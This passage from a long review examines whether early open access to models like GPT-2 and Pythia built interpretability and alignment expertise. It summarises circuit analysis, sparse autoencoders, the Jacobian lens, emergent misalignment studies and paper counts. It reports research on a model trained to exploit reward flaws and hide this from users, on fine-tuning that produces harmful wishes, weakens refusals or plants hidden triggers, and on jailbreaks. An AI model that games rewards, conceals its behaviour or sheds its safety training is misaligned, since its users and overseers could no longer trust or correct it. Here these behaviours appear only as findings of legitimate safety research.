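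3. Let the later layers continue from the altered value, and see how much the prediction changes.

For the saved text, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones so that no name was the right answer. If overwriting a head's output with a value from that text removed most of the lead "Mary" had over "John", the head had been carrying information that the prediction depended on. Because a head can influence the output directly or through other heads, the team developed path patching, which changes a head's effect only along chosen routes through the network. Path patching extends a technique that Vig and colleagues had introduced to language models in 2020.

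The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first found a few heads in late layers that copied whatever name they attended to. Then they looked for what directed those heads to "Mary", and found four earlier heads that turned them away from "John". Continuing this way, they found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group of heads | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as coming after "John" |
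| Duplicate token heads | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal by a different route, using the previous token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Turn the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against mistakes |
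| Backup name mover heads | Do the copying if the name mover heads stop working |

Together, the heads collect the names, drop any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

To check this account, the team measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one, on average. The difference was 3.56 for the whole model. They switched off the attention heads outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of the original performance. The researchers call this test faithfulness.

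Faithfulness is a fairly weak test, however, because an explanation can pass it while missing part of the mechanism. When the team switched off all the name mover heads, performance fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Yet a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads still came within 0.1 of the full model.

So they also tested completeness, which means that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when the researchers searched for the worst combinations, they found some where the two differed by as much as 3.09, almost the entire original difference. They also found that every head in the circuit contributed something, though a few contributed only about 1%.

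The explanation did help the researchers find a weakness in GPT-2 small. If the model outputs the name that hasn't occurred twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate with an extra mention of John was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that somebody could have found these examples by trial and error. Still, few observations made by exploring GPT-3 by hand had a control like the extra mention of John.

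The circuit covered a tiny part of what GPT-2 small can do, and the team did not explain the layers between the attention heads. They compared their work to biologists' detailed study of a model organism, which produces knowledge and techniques that help with other species. A quick look at the next larger GPT-2 suggested a more complicated mechanism.

Researchers kept using the task after interest in how that particular model solved it had faded. In 2023, they used it to test a different method on Pythia. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to it on GPT-2 small, partly because there was so much earlier work to compare with. By then the circuit was so well known that AI systems could describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from GPT-5 that gives the main groups of heads and roughly what they do, but wrongly credits the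 discovery to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may therefore only be recalling it. Similarly, someone who reproduces the circuit from a tutorial has learned to use the tools but hasn't shown that they could work out an unknown mechanism.

### TransformerLens

Wang and colleagues published their code in a version of Easy-Transformer, a library later renamed TransformerLens. The library loads an open model and lets a researcher read or overwrite any activation with a few lines of code. Before such libraries existed, researchers had to find and modify the relevant part of each model's code themselves.

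Neel Nanda wrote the library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he found the tools for open models frustrating. His experience complicates the idea that early open access trained people who then took their skills to the laboratories. He learned what good tools were like inside a laboratory and then built them for everyone else, though the library would have been useless without open models to load.

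It also reduced the advantage of early practice, because newcomers no longer had to write the code for patching experiments themselves. The skill that remained scarce was deciding which activation to patch, which text to take the replacement from and whether the result supported the explanation. The circuit researchers' discovery of the backup heads illustrates why this is difficult, since no library would have flagged the need to look for them.

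### Sparse autoencoders on Pythia

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't tell from a high value which of them the model has detected. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition. A layer with 512 numbers can represent more than 512 features if each feature is a pattern across many of the numbers and only a few features are present at a time. The patterns overlap but rarely interfere with one another.

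A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these patterns. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained some on activations from two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. This was the project that moved to EleutherAI's server. Given an activation x, the autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature is present:

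c = ReLU(Mx + b).

M and b are numbers that it learns, and ReLU changes any negative result to zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The features f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of M. Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The squared term measures the error in rebuilding the activation. The sum penalizes using many features or using them strongly, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

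For example, suppose that x is (1.2, 1.6) and the available features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 2.8α, or as 2 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 2α. Training therefore favours the second option, which uses one feature instead of two. Training doesn't require labels for the features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they mean.

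Cunningham and colleagues used a method from OpenAI to score descriptions of features. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. For example, GPT-4's description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a description about the letter W scored 0.55. One feature's description scored below zero, meaning the predictions were negatively correlated with the real values.

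On average, the features were easier to describe than individual numbers in the activations or the directions that standard statistical methods find. The advantage was large in early layers but had almost vanished by the last one. The team noted that the scoring method could be responsible for this decline, since it ignores a feature's effect on the output. For example, one late feature was active mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s", which often follows an apostrophe.

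They also tested the features on Redwood's name task, again using activation patching but with learned features in place of attention heads. They ran Pythia on a sentence with a different indirect object, saved the features' strengths, and copied some of them into a run on the original sentence. Changing a few features brought the model's predictions closer to those for the other sentence than changing the same number of directions found by a standard statistical method.

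The project depended heavily on other people's published work. Its models and much of its text came from EleutherAI, its test task from Redwood and its method of scoring descriptions from OpenAI. It also used an algorithm for finding circuits automatically, which Arthur Conmy, one of the GPT-2 circuit researchers, had developed with others. A small team affiliated with EleutherAI and several AI safety organisations could combine these parts because they were all public.

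### Anthropic's parallel work

Anthropic published its own paper on the same approach, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023, a month after the Pythia paper. Anthropic trained the one-layer model used in the paper, so it could make the model simple enough to study thoroughly. Cunningham and colleagues had to work with existing models, but anyone could download the same Pythia weights and check their results.

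The two papers came out so close together that it is hard to argue the method would have arrived much later without open models. Both groups could draw on sparse dictionary learning, a mathematical technique from the 1990s, and on Anthropic's work on superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had proposed sparse autoencoders for this purpose in 2022, while at Conjecture, and had shown on artificial data that the method could recover features they already knew. EleutherAI's founders started Conjecture, which connects the method to EleutherAI, but an experiment on artificial data doesn't require access to GPT-2 or GPT-J.

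Pythia let people outside the big laboratories take part in interpretability research. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites the Pythia work alongside Anthropic's.

Laboratories then applied the method to much larger models. Anthropic reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, led similar work at OpenAI that included GPT-4. The basic objective was still recognisable, but the details changed. Cunningham and colleagues mostly used the same weights to detect a feature and to rebuild the activation, and their main comparison used twice as many features as the activation had numbers. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a version with separate weights for the two steps and far more features than numbers in the activation.

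Researchers have also tried to fix particular faults in sparse autoencoders. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites several redesigned autoencoders from 2024 and 2025, and a study of absorption, where one feature takes over cases that should have activated another. It also cites a paper in which Belrose and two others argue for transcoders, a related method for reproducing what part of the network computes instead of rebuilding its activation. By October 2026 there was enough doubt for a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), to examine whether the features are real, interpretable and useful. The method evidently spread, but people who learned it in 2023 have had to revise much of what they learned.

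### From the logit lens to Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link between these early methods and current models. The researchers looked for concepts that Claude is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't write them at that moment. Most of their experiments are on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these concepts to thoughts that a person can describe and use deliberately, unlike the brain activity that controls posture.

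Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens if you change an activation very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's activations, both for the current token and for later ones. Averaging this effect over many texts gives a matrix J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

JacobianLens(h) = norm(Jh) · W.

If J leaves every activation unchanged, the method is the logit lens. The team used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though 10 texts were enough to outperform the older lenses in their tests.

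| Lens | What it does to h before the final output step | How researchers obtain the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | They don't need one |
| Tuned lens | Changes it to Ah + b | By training A and b to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | Changes it to Jh | By averaging the effects of small changes over many texts |

The two lenses give different answers in the toy model if layer 3 adds (0, 2) to every activation. The tuned lens adds it too, so it gives "Paris" after layer 2. But a small change to the activation after layer 2 is the same after layer 3, so J leaves the activation unchanged and the Jacobian lens gives "London". The tuned lens is better for predicting what the model will eventually output, and the Jacobian lens for finding what it had computed by a given layer.

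Something similar happened in Claude on a question where the model had to work out "Mars" on the way to the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew the intermediate concept in advance. The Jacobian lens showed that concept most often and the tuned lens least often.

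Their work builds directly on the logit lens, which they found very useful in practice even on Claude. They also credit the tuned lens with the idea of a separate correction for each layer, but they reject its way of learning the correction. Belrose's team designed the tuned lens to predict the final output, and it was still the best of the three at that. But anyone who had concluded from the 2023 results that it was the better lens for every purpose would have chosen the wrong tool for this work.

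The connection to patching is looser. When Claude had silently chosen soccer as its sport, the researchers removed the "soccer" part of its activations and added the same amount of "rugby", and Claude answered "Rugby". The calculation closely resembles the one Cunningham and colleagues used on Pythia, since both change an activation along chosen directions and leave the rest alone. But patching was common by 2026, so the resemblance doesn't show that the team got it from the Pythia paper or the GPT-2 circuit. Two members of the team also trained sparse autoencoders for side experiments, which showed that only a small fraction of the autoencoders' features line up with the Jacobian lens's directions.

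The refinement mattered for alignment research. Anthropic had earlier trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in its reward system and to hide this from users. The Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" inside that model even on harmless questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", while the logit lens showed neither. The researchers knew what they had hidden in the model, which made the words easier to interpret. They warn that the lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and that a well-practised bad behaviour might not show up. They don't claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough to keep a model safe.

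Anthropic released code for the method and published an online demonstration that uses open models. Outsiders still can't run the method on Claude's weights, but they can use weaker models to practise the same technique that Anthropic uses.

### The people behind the methods

Several people worked on more than one of these methods. Conmy worked on the GPT-2 circuit, then on the automatic search for circuits, and in 2024 on an improved sparse autoencoder. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the circuit and tuned lens papers. Logan Riggs Smith worked on the tuned lens and then the Pythia autoencoders. Wes Gurnee, lead author on the 2026 paper, had published studies of neurons in Pythia and GPT-2 before he worked on Claude.

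These histories are better evidence that expertise carried over than a change of employer is, because they show what people did next and that it was good enough for others to use. Gurnee's is the most direct, since he went from studying open models to inventing a method for a frontier model. But all of these people kept working on new models in between, so it is hard to tell how much of their later success came from the early practice. Gurnee's studies also date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence on whether access in 2019 or 2020 was necessary.

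Joshua Batson worked on Anthropic's 2023 sparse autoencoders and then on the Jacobian lens, and he could use the company's own models for that work. nostalgebraist is not listed as an author on the tuned lens paper or the 2026 paper, although both start from the logit lens.

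## Experiments on whether small-model findings hold in larger models

The line of interpretability work from the logit lens to Claude succeeded, and in 2026 the methods that survived are easier to notice than the ones that didn't. Controlled comparisons are a better check because researchers run the same test on several models and report the failures too. On the whole, general patterns found in small models have carried over to larger ones better than details have. But these experiments compare models rather than people, so they are only indirect evidence about expertise.

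### Retraining the same model

Training a model again from different random starting weights is the smallest change researchers can make to it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in this way, and five of GPT-2 medium. They looked at neurons, units in the part of each layer that comes after attention. Each neuron produces one number per token.

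The team ran 100 million tokens through the copies and looked for neurons in different copies that were active on the same tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some pairs would match fairly well by luck. The researchers therefore also measured how well each neuron matched random mixtures of another copy's neurons, and subtracted that:

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match with a neuron − best match with a random mixture).

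If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the random mixtures reach 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. The team counted neurons above 0.5 as shared. The copies shared 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium, and 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million weights.

Someone who had memorised what each neuron does in one copy would therefore know very little about the neurons in another. But the shared neurons were unusually easy to interpret. For example, one was active in medical text, and others were active on words beginning with a particular letter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of shared neurons stayed shared at later stages of training.

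A broader pattern was more consistent across models. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of related tokens, such as years, become increasingly common. Near the very end, neurons that lower such scores are more common. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five copies of the model, and largely the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

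### The name task at different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia models of different sizes on the name task from GPT-2 small, in which the model has to complete "John gave the drink to" with "Mary". It also covered three other simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Pythia suited the comparison because EleutherAI had trained every size on the same text and saved 154 copies of each model during training.

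The team looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Patching every connection separately in so many copies would have taken too long, so they ranked the connections with a quicker approximation. They then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

Most of the models learned a given task after training on roughly the same amount of text. Name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The roles of individual heads were less stable. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model could still do the task.

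To test whether the model was still solving the task in the same way, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the kinds of head already found in GPT-2. If disabling every head that could affect a step reduces the right name's lead by 2 points, and disabling only the expected heads reduces it by 1.5 points, that step scores 75%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. Once the circuit had formed, they stayed fairly steady for the rest of training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

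The 160-million-weight Pythia model didn't use duplicate token heads, although the larger ones did. In GPT-2 small, some heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the right name, while similar heads in Pythia helped by lowering the score of the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Assuming that Pythia's circuit was an exact copy of GPT-2's would have led to mistakes, but knowing the GPT-2 circuit was a very good place to start.

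This is the strongest evidence that a detailed explanation of a small model can apply to a larger one. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers chose tasks that small models could do and tested only one family of models. Tigges and colleagues thought it very possible that harder tasks, which can have several solutions, would show different trends.

### A task that small models can't do

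*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers MMLU, the multiple-choice exam whose marking had misled EleutherAI's volunteers. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. It got 68% of the questions right when it had to answer with a letter. A version with 7 billion weights got only 26% this way, barely better than guessing. Its score rose to 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, so it apparently had slightly more knowledge than it could express as a letter.

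The smaller model couldn't choose the right letter, so nobody could have found the circuit for doing so there. But the methods from small models still worked on the large one. The team multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix, much as the logit lens does with a whole activation, to see which components raised the score of the right letter. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 other blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive effect. Patching those 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen questions.

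Some of the heads attended to the labels A to D and copied the correct one. The researchers thought these heads might use a general representation of an item's place in a list. This explanation held when they changed the punctuation. When they replaced A to D with random letters, however, their simplified account recovered only a third to a half of the effect, so they had located the important heads but only partly explained them.

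The team also got some confusing results from patching and suspected that the cause was backup heads, which the GPT-2 researchers had discovered. Experience with GPT-2 would have helped here, but so would reading the GPT-2 paper, which Lieberum and colleagues cite.

### Emergent misalignment

Alignment researchers also need to know whether small models misbehave in the same ways as large ones. A good test is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. For example, training on insecure code led a model to express a wish to harm people.

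In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models. A researcher who had only weaker models and this dataset could easily have missed the effect.

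According to Betley and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect in much smaller models by changing the examples to bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. In two of the three model families tested, larger models were more misaligned.

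Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested both kinds of example on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, scoring how the models completed 240 sentences. Only two models, both with over 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both insecure-code training runs, and three more showed it in one. All 12 models showed it after training on reckless medical advice.

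Small models can therefore stand in for large ones with some training examples but not others. Even the medical result should be read cautiously, because several test sentences were about safety and harm, which is close to what the models had just learned to get wrong. Only 7 of the 12 models also became less truthful on a separate test.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The correlation for code depends heavily on a few very large models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Models that started out better aligned also tended to worsen more, even allowing for size, so size alone probably doesn't explain the differences.

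Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect more carefully in eight open models, training each model once on each of 13 sets of examples. They dropped test questions on the same subject as the training examples, and for nearly every set they trained a comparison model on good answers to the same prompts. They scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A small model might therefore match a large one's overall rate and still be a poor substitute for it in a study of deception, for example.

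### Explaining and correcting the misbehaviour

Researchers have also applied the older interpretability methods to this problem. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Misaligned behaviour is spread over a whole response, unlike the one-word answer in the name task, so they looked for a direction in the activations that separated misaligned responses from aligned ones. They then used patching to find the heads that pushed the model along that direction.

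Three heads were among the top five for all three copies. When the researchers replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model, the copies misbehaved less.

| Training advice | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
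| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Patching was evidently still useful for a problem nobody had described when researchers first used the method on GPT-2. But Haseeb and Tahir used only nine prompts for these figures, and all three copies came from the same original model, which makes shared heads much less surprising. The result doesn't show that larger models or other families use corresponding heads.

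Advice about preventing misalignment has been less consistent. Betley and colleagues found that a 32-billion-weight coding model's coding skill and misbehaviour kept growing together, so they doubted that stopping training early would help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it often helped. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused misalignment, they could stop before the misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They never could when they trained on medical advice. A recommendation based on one model and one kind of example would have been wrong for some other models or examples.

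*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how many training examples it takes to correct a fault in Qwen models of different sizes. The number scaled as model size to the power −1.05 for untruthfulness and −0.52 for risky dispositions, so doubling a model's size cut the examples needed by about half for untruthfulness and 30% for risky dispositions. But removing a hidden trigger for bad behaviour took 128 to 256 examples at every size, provided the researchers knew the trigger. Correcting the smallest model reduced its general ability, and only one of six runs on untruthfulness and risky dispositions reached the target without too much damage. Someone who had worked only with that model might have concluded that the corrections don't work.

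### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest disappointment. After the early work on Pythia, researchers hoped that the features these autoencoders find would help with practical tasks, such as detecting when a user intends harm, even in prompts unlike those used for training. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at this task than linear probes.

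A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. It is much like the small classifiers that Leahy's group had trained on GPT activations years earlier. This simpler tool took little compute and worked very well, and the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

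Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform other methods, and the autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results. According to a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, apparent advantages repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong method to compare against.

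More basically, the features may not be real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recovered known features from artificial data in 2022, but their success may have depended on easier conditions.

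None of this directly contradicts the Pythia paper, which claimed that the features were easier to describe than the alternatives, not that they would beat a probe at detecting harmful prompts. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders may still be especially good at discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for, even if they are worse at acting on known ones. This seems reasonable, since a probe needs labelled examples, but it is a narrower use than many researchers had hoped for.

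### What held and what didn't

| Outcome | Result from earlier or smaller models | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The finding held | Main steps of the name task in GPT-2 small | Pythia models used largely the same steps |
| The finding held | Late neurons raise scores, then the last ones lower them | Researchers saw the same pattern in larger Pythia models |
| The finding held | Bad medical advice causes broader misbehaviour | All 12 open models showed it, up to 671 billion weights |
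| The method held but the finding changed | Particular heads solve the name task | Different heads did the work, and some had the opposite effect |
| The method held but the finding changed | Patching locates a circuit in GPT-2 | It located a different circuit in Chinchilla, with only a partial explanation |
| The method held but the finding changed | A given number of examples corrects a fault | For some faults, larger models needed fewer |
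| Failure | Most neurons in one copy of GPT-2 | Other copies had no close match |
| Failure | Insecure code has little effect outside coding in most smaller models | It caused broad misbehaviour in GPT-4o and two very large open models |
| Failure | Sparse autoencoder features seem promising for practical tasks | Simpler methods did as well or better |

The failure in the last row differs from the others because the early results had never been compared with the best simple alternative, so the increase in model size doesn't fully explain it.

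### Findings and skills

Skills that researchers learn on a small model can remain useful even when a finding from that model doesn't hold in a larger one. For example, someone who learned patching on GPT-2 might expect to see duplicate token heads in a small Pythia model. If they run the experiment and find that the model doesn't use them, they can revise their explanation.

The work on sparse autoencoders seems to show good research judgement. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on an improved sparse autoencoder, co-wrote DeepMind's negative results, and Neel Nanda worked on both those results and the probing paper. They tested a method they had invested in against a simple alternative and published the disappointing results.

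The researchers may not have needed early language models to acquire this judgement, though. Comparing a new method with a strong simple one is ordinary good practice in statistics, and someone trained in another field might have insisted on it sooner. According to the post about the probing work, the researchers learned the importance of strong baselines from this project, so at least some of the lesson came in 2024 or 2025 rather than from GPT-2.

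A successful replication also doesn't show that early practice was necessary. The name task's circuit is in the model's weights whether the person looking for it began practicing in 2019 or 2024. Tigges and colleagues generated their sentences with the original researchers' program, and Haseeb and Tahir used Turner and colleagues' training examples and a well-known technique. A capable newcomer could do a lot with those materials.

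Emergent misalignment is a useful case because researchers first discovered it by retraining a model through OpenAI's service. Owain Evans, who supervised that work, had co-written TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of truthfulness that researchers used on GPT-3. His career is consistent with the idea that early practice helps researchers notice important problems later. But Betley and colleagues said the initial findings surprised even researchers in the field, so years of experience evidently hadn't enabled many of them to predict the results.

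To measure skill, an experimenter would have to compare researchers on the same unfamiliar models. They could train several models with different hidden faults, give them to people who started before 2022 and to more recent entrants, and count how many faults each group found in a week. The groups would need similar total experience, or the results would mostly reflect who had worked longer. Even then, a higher score for the early group wouldn't show that early access had built its members' skill, because the most talented people may have been the ones who started early.

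### Reasoning and tool use

Some current systems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents also use tools. Findings from simpler models can still apply to these systems. For example, Betley and colleagues report that other researchers have found emergent misalignment in reasoning models. But studying these systems takes several skills that people had little or no chance to learn from working with GPT-2.

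One problem is working out why repeated attempts at the same question end differently. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 8 has a consistent error, or bias, while a model that answers 4, 10 and 16 is right on average but has high variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models' answers generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer. In an experiment on artificial tasks with long sequences, increasing the model's size reduced bias much more than variance. People who used Loom with GPT-3 already knew to look at several continuations. With a reasoning model, they also have to find the step where the attempts diverged and decide whether the divergence reflects a stable tendency or an accident.

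Researchers also need to check whether the written reasoning produced the answer. They can change one step and see whether the conclusion changes, an approach similar to patching. But the model may correct the altered step, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. GPT-2 rarely produced a chain of reasoning good enough for this problem to arise.

Tool use makes controlled comparisons much harder. In the name task, two runs differ by a few names, so the researcher can line them up token by token. If a patch makes an agent search for a different phrase, the agent receives different web pages, and everything after that differs too. The researcher has to record and replay what the tools returned, or rebuild the environment for each run. They also have to find out what the agent did to files or accounts, because those actions may not appear in its final answer.

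Rare failures also matter more when an agent takes many steps. If an agent takes a harmful action once in every 1,000 steps, someone who checks 100 separate steps has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the agent will do something harmful in nearly one in ten 100-step tasks. The main experiments on emergent misalignment mostly scored single answers or completed sentences, so researchers got little practice at finding failures of this kind.

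## Paper counts and natural experiments

Paper counts and coding records cover hundreds or thousands of researchers, unlike the experiments on the name task and emergent misalignment, which compared models. A few studies also compare what researchers did before and after their access changed. These records and studies are the most systematic evidence on whether access affected research. But they all measure output, such as papers, citations or code contributions. None measures researchers' skill, or whether skill gained on one model helped with another.

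### What researchers did with the weights

The largest count comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) picked eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. This gave them 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, and in 258 of these the researchers did something that required the weights. Without duplicates, the count was 242 of 516 papers.

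They sorted these papers into seven uses. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways.

| Use | What researchers did | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further for a particular task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studied its weights, activations or other internals | 27% |
| Compression | Made it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
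| Modification | Changed it in some other way, for example to handle longer texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Trained it on a large new body of text | 8% |
| Combination | Joined it to another model, such as one that reads images | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measured how it ran on different machines | 1% |

Examination, the use closest to interpretability, accounts for 27% of the papers, or about 70. One team worked out how the parts of a model that follow attention build up its predictions. Another found layers that helped Llama-2 and Mistral resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) and edited those layers to strengthen the defence.

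However, Miller and colleagues recorded what researchers did to a model, not why, so the 27% is not a count of interpretability papers. Their discussion of examination includes a project that used a model's internals to design images that could take control of its output. That project was useful security research, but it didn't aim to explain the model. The figure also leaves out alignment research that relied only on fine-tuning.

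### The GPT-2 papers

Of the 100 most cited papers that mentioned GPT-2, 49 needed the weights, so the model was clearly useful for work that couldn't be done through a query service. These 100 came from a set of 1,163 papers with at least two citations, and the other 1,063 may not have used the model in the same way. Many of the papers that didn't need the weights only mentioned GPT-2 in passing.

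GPT-2 is also the only early model in the sample. The other seven families came out in mid-2023 or later and account for 209 of the 258 papers (81%). GPT-J, Pythia and the original LLaMA are missing because Miller and colleagues chose popular models that did well on benchmarks. They acknowledge that this excludes some models that researchers valued for other reasons, such as having saved copies from during training. Pythia is one such model, so their count probably misses a good deal of interpretability research. Most of the papers it does include provide little evidence about access before 2023.

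The GPT-2 papers they single out as influential are mostly about efficiency. In 2021, researchers at Stanford used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without updating most of its weights. Others have cited that paper more than 4,000 times. In 2022, another university team changed how GPT-2 calculates attention so that it needed less memory and ran faster, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the improvement. These are real benefits of releasing GPT-2, but they helped anyone training models, including people who wanted to make models more capable.

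A citation count doesn't show how much people learned by writing the 49 papers, though it's reasonable to guess that they learned something. It also doesn't show whether a paper was a student's first project or the work of somebody who had studied neural networks for ten years, or what the researchers did next. The career histories at least recorded people's moves from one job to another, although they overrepresented those who succeeded.

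### Why 258 and 137 aren't comparable

Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found that 137 of them had used one. That is about half the open-model count, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. The team reviewed far more papers on open models, and it left out those that only sent prompts to a model, which doesn't require the weights, but included such papers in the closed-model count.

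Of the 137 closed-model papers in the sample, 129 used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all by prompting the models rather than fine-tuning them. The team knew that OpenAI allowed some fine-tuning, so they searched for examples and found eight papers that had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Because the team searched specifically for fine-tuning, we can't use those eight papers to estimate how common fine-tuning through a service was.

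The counts are better evidence about the range of possible research. Researchers using closed models almost always sent prompts and studied the answers, while those using open models could also do seven other things, five of which were impossible without the weights. The other two, fine-tuning and examination, were possible through some services, but only in a limited form. For fine-tuning, OpenAI let users upload a small file of examples, adjust a few settings and watch a few measures of progress. During the CSET project it cut the maximum file size from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes, so researchers could also lose options they had planned around.

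Limited access was still enough for some important safety research. One team used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, and the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on over 50,000 ordinary examples also weakened its safety training, though that wasn't the intent. Another team used 3,600 examples to show that GPT-3 could learn that "A is B" without learning that "B is A", and found the same in LLaMA. People who did this work could have gained relevant skill without looking inside a model. If so, a count of papers that needed weights will leave out some of the skill people gained from early access.

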